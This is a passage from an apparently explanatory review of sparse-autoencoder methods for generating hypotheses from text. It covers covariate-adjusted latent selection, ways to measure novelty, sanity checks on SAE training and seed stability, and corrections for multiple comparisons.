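A hypothesis is more useful to specialists if it concerns the comparison they care about. In *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, Xu, Liu and Ai modify HypotheSAEs so that researchers can name other variables (covariates), such as topic or period, and look for differences that hold within the groups those variables define.

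The phrase "I ask unanimous consent", which the majority party in Congress uses most, shows why this matters. Suppose the data contain 1,000 speeches by each party under each kind of majority, and the phrase appears as follows:

| | Republican speeches | Democratic speeches | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican majority | 300 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 | +20 points |
| Democratic majority | 100 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 | −20 points |
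| All speeches | 400 of 2,000 | 400 of 2,000 | 0 |

An ordinary regression on all the speeches shows no difference between the parties, although the phrase indicates the speaker's party under either majority. If 95 percent of each party's speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority, the phrase would appear in 580 Republican speeches and 220 Democratic ones. The regression would show an 18-point gap, which would make the phrase look typically Republican.

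Xu and colleagues propose two corrections, both of which change only how HypotheSAEs selects latents. One adds interaction terms. For each covariate $C_p$, every latent gets an extra column that equals its activation where the covariate is present and zero elsewhere. The regression then predicts the outcome from

$$\eta = Z\beta + C\delta + \sum_p (Z \odot C_p)\,\gamma_p$$

Here $\beta$ is the effect of each latent when the covariates are absent, $\gamma_p$ is how much that effect changes when covariate $p$ is present, and $\delta$ is the effect of the covariates themselves. A latent ranks highly if either its $\beta$ or one of its $\gamma$s is large. In the table, the covariate could mark a Republican majority. A speech that contains the phrase is 31 points less likely to be Republican than one that doesn't when there is no Republican majority, and 31 points more likely when there is. This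 change of about 62 points would make the latent stand out. However, each covariate adds as many columns as there are latents, and nearly all the entries in those columns are zero if the covariate is rare.

The other correction subtracts group averages from both the latents and the outcome:

$$\tilde z_{i,m} = z_{i,m} - \bar z_m^{(g_i)}, \qquad \tilde y_i = y_i - \bar y^{(g_i)}$$

where $g_i$ is the group that document $i$ belongs to. The regression can then use only differences within groups. It also gives documents from small groups more weight, so that if one group has 10 percent of the documents and another has 90 percent, each document in the small group counts nine times as much. This method assumes that the effect has the same direction in every group. In the table, the two gaps would still cancel.

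### Tests with planted subgroups

Xu and colleagues tested both corrections on summaries of bills in Congress. In one set of tests, they built two collections that differed on six topics, and the methods had to find the differences on three social-policy topics. For example, one collection might have mental-health bills where the other had bills about the drug industry. The researchers gave the methods the topics but not the differences within them. Lowering the share of social-policy bills in the first collection made the task harder. In the other test, the differences reversed after 2011, as in the table above.

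These are the average F1 scores over ten runs:

| Method | Social policy at 50% | Social policy at 20% | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary selection of latents | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Group averages and reweighting | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Interaction terms | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Language model told the covariates | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Language model shown examples of each true difference | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.79 |

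Each of the two corrections works only in the situation it was designed for, so a researcher has to know in advance whether a reversal is likely, or check the groups separately. Telling a language model the covariates didn't replace these corrections, and neither a stronger model nor more sample texts consistently helped. The comparison somewhat favours the SAE methods, because Xu and colleagues chose the SAE's size by how well its hypotheses matched the true differences on validation data but didn't tune the prompts in this way.

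### Two experts per dataset

They then compared the reweighting method with ordinary selection on two real datasets. One contained speeches in Congress from 2005 to 2007, with a covariate for whether a speech discussed policy or only procedure. The other contained about 10,000 segments of maths lessons. Its outcome was how well the teacher dealt with students' mistakes, and its covariate was how well the teacher managed behaviour.

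Two researchers in each field read ten hypotheses from each method, without knowing which method had produced them, and rated how helpful each hypothesis was on a scale from 1 to 5. The methods' hypotheses mostly overlapped, so Xu and colleagues compared only those that just one method had found.

| Dataset | Unique hypotheses per method | Ordinary selection | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | 2 | 2.75 | 3.25 |
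| Maths lessons | 3 | 2.33 | 3.00 |
| Both | 5 | 2.50 | 3.10 |

With two raters and five hypotheses, each overall average comes from ten ratings. The ratings total 31 for reweighting and 25 for ordinary selection, so one rater who was a point more generous to each reweighted hypothesis would account for five of the six points between them. Xu and colleagues report no significance test or measure of agreement between raters. They describe the ratings as evidence that the method can find useful hypotheses, and that is about as much as the ratings can support. The experts were not shown hypotheses from the interaction method, because Xu and colleagues expected reversals to be rare in practice.

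The lesson examples are more persuasive than the averages. Ordinary selection found that weaker teachers spend more time telling students to put things away, whereas reweighting showed that better teachers ask students to explain concepts to each other, which is closer to what an education researcher would want to know about correcting mistakes.

In the congressional speeches, both methods still returned requests for unanimous consent. The covariate separates procedural speeches from the rest, but the majority party may also make more of these requests within the procedural speeches.

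The ratings for Congress also show that hypotheses rated more helpful can be weaker predictors of party. The two hypotheses that only reweighting found, about border security and the strength of the economy, differed between the parties by just 1.6 and 0.7 percentage points across all the speeches. One of the lower-rated hypotheses from ordinary selection, about criticism of unfair procedure, differed by 16.8 points.

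### Three ways to measure novelty

None of these raters had to say whether a hypothesis was new to them. A political scientist may find it helpful to read that Republicans talk about border security without learning anything new.

Asking experts directly whether a finding is new would be an improvement, but they would be answering after seeing it. Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms* describes work by the economists Stefano DellaVigna, Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt, who point out that hindsight bias then makes results look more obvious than they were. A literature search avoids this bias, but a finding can be absent from the literature without being important. For example, Sengupta and colleagues list as novel the finding that people's stories use phrases such as "alternative facts" more often than AI-written ones do, which probably nobody had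 published before.

Measuring performance, as Yan and colleagues did with their volunteers, catches hypotheses that sound good but don't help. But it doesn't measure novelty, because a hypothesis that everyone already believes can help just as much as a new one. It also misses patterns that aren't visible in the task. The duplicate diary entries would probably have failed the volunteers' test, since a single short excerpt rarely contains both copies.

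The remaining option is to record a prediction before showing the result. DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt launched a platform that collects such predictions for social-science experiments. None of the SAE studies described here has tried this with people, but Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, did something similar with a language model. Their system, which uses no SAE, proposes hypotheses about tables of data and tests them. It asks the model several times whether a hypothesis is true, before and after showing it the result, and counts a surprise when the model's average belief crosses 50 percent. For example, if 8 of 10 answers are "true" beforehand and 1 of 10 afterwards, the estimated belief falls from 0.75 to 0.45 and the system counts a surprise.

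People with advanced degrees in science or engineering found 67 percent of the resulting hypotheses surprising. When the system searched for hypotheses that the model rated surprising, interesting or useful, people found 11, 15 and 21 percent surprising, respectively. Yet people rated all four sets about equally interesting (73 to 76 percent) and useful (78 to 80 percent). Ratings of interest therefore didn't reflect the large differences in how surprising people found the hypotheses.

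Asking experts to predict results can still miss hypotheses that are new to them. An editor might correctly say that headlines mentioning shock get more clicks without ever having thought of the idea before being asked. To measure this, researchers would have to collect the experts' own hypotheses before showing them the SAE's. They could reverse the direction of half of the SAE's hypotheses, so that experts get no credit for agreeing with everything. Suppose 20 political scientists judge the results, and 19 correctly predict the one about border security but only 9 correctly predict another. The second result is news to the field, even if all 20 later call it obvious. If most of them correctly predict the direction of a hypothesis that none of them had listed, the SAE has contributed an idea they hadn't thought to test, even though the result didn't surprise them.

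## Checks on the feature dictionary itself

The tests so far evaluate the hypotheses produced with an SAE, but not the SAE itself. A hypothesis may depend little on what the SAE learned. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match a real pattern by chance, and others will seem to differ between two datasets even when there is no real difference. Researchers can check for this by repeating the search with a deliberately degraded SAE, a retrained SAE or no SAE, and by correcting for the number of latents they searched.

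### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues trained SAEs on activations from Gemma 2 2B while keeping some of the weights at or near their random starting values. Their "frozen decoder" SAE keeps every latent's direction fixed at its starting value, while the encoder learns when each latent should fire. The "frozen encoder" SAE keeps the encoder's weights fixed and learns the directions, along with how strong a signal each latent needs before it fires. In the "soft-frozen" SAE, directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.

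These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on the usual tests, though they should do much worse if the tests measure what an SAE has learned. On interpretability, which is how accurately a language model can use a latent's label to predict where it fires, they scored 0.87 against 0.90 for the fully trained SAEs. On sparse probing, which tests how well the single best latent detects a named concept, they scored 0.69 against 0.72. On causal editing, which tests whether changing latents can, for example, move Paris to Japan without changing the language its people speak, they scored 0.73 against 0.72.

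However, the 0.69 and the 0.73 come from different SAEs:

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Across all settings, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. Training therefore helps, but less than most people would have expected. The frozen encoder also did badly on interpretability, with only about 30 percent of its latents scoring above 0.7.

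The number of latents probably explains part of this. These SAEs have 73,728 latents, and the one that best detects a given concept may do so quite well even if nothing trained it to. The SAE with the frozen decoder also has a trained encoder, so its latents can still respond to real patterns in text.

Korznikov and colleagues also made synthetic activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four types of SAE explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features. The fourth, TopK, which HypotheSAEs uses, recovered 43 percent. The SAEs found mainly the most common features, which is worrying for anyone hoping to discover rare ones. However, real features are correlated in ways this simulation leaves out.

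Random controls don't always do this well. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, cites a test of control over a known circuit in a language model, where SAEs with frozen decoders did markedly worse than trained ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) replaced a trained encoder with a random one that had the same number of latents and sparsity. The trained SAE was significantly better in 16 of 17 comparisons on matching tasks in areas such as formal mathematics and computer code. It also did better on a separate set of biomedical tasks.

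### What a random control would mean for discovery

Nobody appears to have run a frozen-weight control on a discovery task. Korznikov and colleagues didn't, and they didn't test crosscoders either.

This check would be fairly easy to run on the Upworthy headlines. Researchers would train an SAE with a frozen decoder on the same embeddings, select 20 latents, label them and test the labels on the held-out headlines. The fully trained SAE produced 15 significant hypotheses out of 20. If the frozen one also produced about 15, those hypotheses would be just as true, but the result would be due to the rest of the procedure rather than the features the SAE had learned. If the frozen SAE produced only five, that would be good evidence that the learned features matter. Researchers would need several runs of each kind, since the count could easily vary by two or three between runs.

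The result is hard to guess. HypotheSAEs uses far fewer latents than Korznikov and colleagues did, so useful latents are less likely to arise by chance. In the closest existing evidence, *Position* reports that HypotheSAEs produced better hypotheses than the same procedure did when it selected dimensions directly from the text embeddings. This shows that the SAE helps, but not whether the benefit comes from learning the right features or just from having many candidates that each fire on few texts. Testing a frozen SAE would distinguish between these explanations.

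### Different seeds, different latents

SAE training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their seed. They paired the latents of two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

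Between SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B with different random seeds, only 30 percent of latents were shared. For smaller SAEs on Pythia 160M, 42 percent were shared, and even with nine seeds, about 35 percent of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight SAEs. Overlap fell as the number of latents rose and increased with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty had more overlap than TopK SAEs.

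Some of the unshared latents capture real patterns. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 for accuracy, but the other SAE had no similar latent. A researcher who trains a single SAE will therefore miss some patterns that an SAE trained with another seed would have captured.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this for individual latents. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and estimated the probability that latent $i$ comes back as

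$$\hat p_i = \frac{X_i}{95}$$

where $X_i$ is the number of other SAEs that have a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The average was about 0.75. Most latents came back nearly always, and a smaller group came back almost never.

The unstable latents fired less than half as often as the stable ones and contributed little to reconstruction. Their labels tended to describe spelling, capitals or punctuation, and 39 percent contained the word "substring", compared with 11 percent for stable latents. But as a group, the unstable latents occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, so the SAEs seem to divide the same information in different ways. This is more reassuring for broad hypotheses about meaning than for narrow ones about wording, which SAEs are supposed to be especially good at finding.

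Peng, Kleinberg and Garg reached a more optimistic conclusion in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026). They trained SAEs of many sizes on text embeddings, as HypotheSAEs does. About 70 percent of the latents in SAEs of size 4,096 had a match in every larger SAE, up to size 131,072. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 percent of their latents, whereas at most 15 percent of principal components were shared. They theorize that an SAE learns the most common features first and adds rarer ones as it grows.

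These findings are compatible with those of Paulo and Belrose. If common features reappear across training runs and rare ones often don't, a small SAE will look more stable than a large one, and two large SAEs will differ in many of their features.

### The amount of training data

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much data an SAE needs. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million, using the same definition of a shared latent. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B:

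| Training tokens | Shared with reference, BatchTopK | Shared with reference, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

The smaller SAEs were already close to the reference on reconstruction and several other standard tests, so a good score on those tests doesn't mean a second SAE would have the same latents. Loose matches can also be misleading. In one pair with a similarity of about 0.5, the small SAE's latent was about medical topics such as cancer, and its partner was about mathematical expressions and code.

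The table has no upper reference value, such as the overlap between two SAEs both trained on 500 million tokens with different seeds. Two of the three example pairs in the paper have the same index number in both SAEs, which suggests that the runs started from the same random weights. If so, overlap could be lower between runs that start from different random weights.

HypotheSAEs used little data by these standards, training 4,096 latents on 114,000 excerpts for Congress, or about 28 excerpts per latent. The smallest budget Ghosh and colleagues used was between 76 and 305 tokens per latent. The comparison is rough, since an embedding of a whole excerpt isn't much like the activation for one token, but it is a good reason to retrain. Ghosh and colleagues recommend explicitly checking reproducibility whenever individual latents are the object of study.

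### Whether a hypothesis survives retraining

The simplest check is to repeat the whole procedure with, say, ten different seeds and see which hypotheses recur. Comparing hypotheses is better than comparing latents, because a latent may disappear while a neighbouring one leads to the same hypothesis, or it may recur but get a different label. The judge can mark the same held-out texts for every hypothesis, and two hypotheses from different runs count as the same if their marks are strongly correlated.

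Suppose a hypothesis about billing disputes appears in nine of ten training runs and one about parking appears in two. If both predict ratings in held-out reviews, both are true, but a single run would probably have missed the one about parking. Retraining is therefore a better test of whether a list of hypotheses is complete than of whether its items are correct.

Comparing two runs can also give a rough estimate of how many valid hypotheses both missed. Suppose each run finds 15, and ten are in both. The second run found two thirds of what the first did. If it finds two thirds of all valid hypotheses, the total is about 15 ÷ (2/3), or 22 to 23. The two runs found 20 between them, so they missed two or three. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way. The estimate will usually be too low, because some patterns are easier to find than others, and it leaves out any pattern that this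 kind of SAE can't represent.

Retraining matters more when the claim is about the latent itself, as with the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder's latent for American exceptionalism, which appeared in two of three runs. For dataset diffing with a reader model as large as Llama 3.3 70B, training a new SAE takes a lot of compute. Repeating the search with another reader model that already has an SAE is a check that takes less.

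### Searching 61,521 latents at once

Jiang and colleagues compare 61,521 labelled latents when diffing datasets. If the datasets didn't differ at all, testing each latent at the usual 5 percent threshold would give about $0.05 \times 61{,}521 \approx 3{,}076$ false alarms. If 100 latents really differed and the test flagged all of them, about 97 percent of the flagged latents would still be false alarms.

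The Bonferroni correction, which Movva and colleagues apply to their twenty hypotheses, would here divide the threshold by 61,521, giving about 8 in 10 million. Take 1,000 documents on each side and a latent that fires in 10 percent of all the documents. The standard error of the difference in frequency is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9}{1000}} \approx 0.0134$$

A difference must be at least about 4.93 standard errors to pass. That is 6.6 percentage points, such as 13.3 percent against 6.7 percent. Without the correction, 2.6 points would be enough.

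Jiang and colleagues instead rank latents by the size of the difference and relabel the top 200. If the datasets didn't differ, and every latent were independent and fired in 10 percent of documents, the top 200 would still show differences of roughly 3.7 to 5.6 points. The judge would confirm many of the latents with accurate labels, because it reads the same documents and requires a difference of only one point.

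Their biggest findings easily pass the Bonferroni threshold. Grok-4's 46-point lead in inviting further interaction is far larger than chance would produce. Whether the smaller findings pass depends on the base rate. They report that LLaVA-Next is sarcastic 5 points more often than Vicuna-7B. A rise from 0 to 5 percent of 1,000 answers would easily pass, but a rise from 10 to 15 percent would fail.

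### Correlated latents and looser rules

The Bonferroni correction limits false positives however the latents are related, so it is too strict when many of them fire together. If the 61,521 latents came in groups of ten that always fired on the same documents, there would be only about 6,152 separate tests, and dividing the significance threshold by 61,521 would make it ten times too strict.

Researchers can measure the overlap instead of assuming the worst case. They shuffle the documents between the two datasets many times, record the largest standardised difference among all the latents each time, and set the threshold at the value that only 5 percent of shuffles exceed. Shuffling whole documents preserves the correlations between latents, so the threshold accounts for them. The gain is often small. In the example with groups of ten, the required difference falls only from 6.6 to 6.0 points.

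*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, by Jacob Carlson, shows the same on real data. Carlson reanalysed a survey experiment in which some people read that pent-up demand was causing inflation, and tested whether this changed how often each of 5,420 latents appeared in their later answers. The Bonferroni correction gave 97 discoveries and a resampling method gave 106. A looser rule, which keeps the chance of five or more false discoveries below 5 percent, gave 162. In a second experiment, where people read a news article about inflation, the same three methods gave 3, 3 and 17 discoveries.

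The looser rule suits exploration, where one or two false leads among 17 do little harm. But the number of discoveries can exceed the number of separate findings. When Carlson compared work emails written with and without access to ChatGPT, three of the latents that differed reflected the same phrase, "I hope this email finds you well".

Carlson also suggests placebo tests, in which researchers randomly assign people to fake treatment groups and run the same analysis, so any discovery is false. Null pairs of models serve the same purpose in model diffing.

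### Confirming on new documents

Testing a few hypotheses on held-out documents avoids most of the correction for multiple comparisons. Researchers can search all 61,521 latents in one half of the documents, write ten hypotheses, and test only those ten on the other half, with a threshold of 0.05 divided by 10. With 500 documents left on each side of the comparison, a property with a 10 percent base rate needs a difference of about 5.3 points, compared with 6.6 points when testing every latent on all the documents. With 1,000 new documents on each side, a difference of 3.8 points would be enough.

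This also tests the label that people will read, since the judge looks for the property it describes. The drawback is that a real difference has to show up in the search half first, and with 500 documents a side, a difference of 5 points could easily miss the top 200. Splitting is a bigger problem with small datasets. Carlson had only 138 emails left after setting aside a fifth for checking the labels, so he tested every latent on all 138 instead of splitting them again. This didn't bias the tests because his SAE had been trained on other text.

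### Neurons as a baseline

The most basic alternative to an SAE's latents is the network's own neurons. Arora and colleagues found MLP neurons easier to interpret than researchers had long assumed, and others have since found the same. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90 percent of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if positive and negative activations are treated separately. A month later, Anthropic researchers reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability* that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

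The choice of raw numbers matters. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that individual dimensions of the residual stream (the running total passed between a model's layers) are a weak baseline for automated interpretability. But *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) built a dictionary from raw dimensions without any training, and this dictionary matched trained SAEs on sparse probing with 50 features at three of four places in Gemma 3 4B. Sparse probing tests for known concepts, so this result doesn't show that the dictionary would suggest good hypotheses.

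Existing comparisons on discovery tasks test the SAE against the dimensions of text embeddings, and the SAE has won them. Cammarata's and Anthropic's claims instead concern neurons inside a language model, which no published discovery test seems to include. Dataset diffing would be a natural first test. Each MLP layer of Llama 3.3 70B has 28,672 neurons, so counting positive and negative activations separately gives 57,344 candidates, close to the 61,521 labelled latents that Jiang and colleagues searched. Researchers would have to choose an activation level above which a neuron counts as present, and could then rank, label and judge the candidates as before. The neurons need no extra training, so the results would not depend on an SAE seed.
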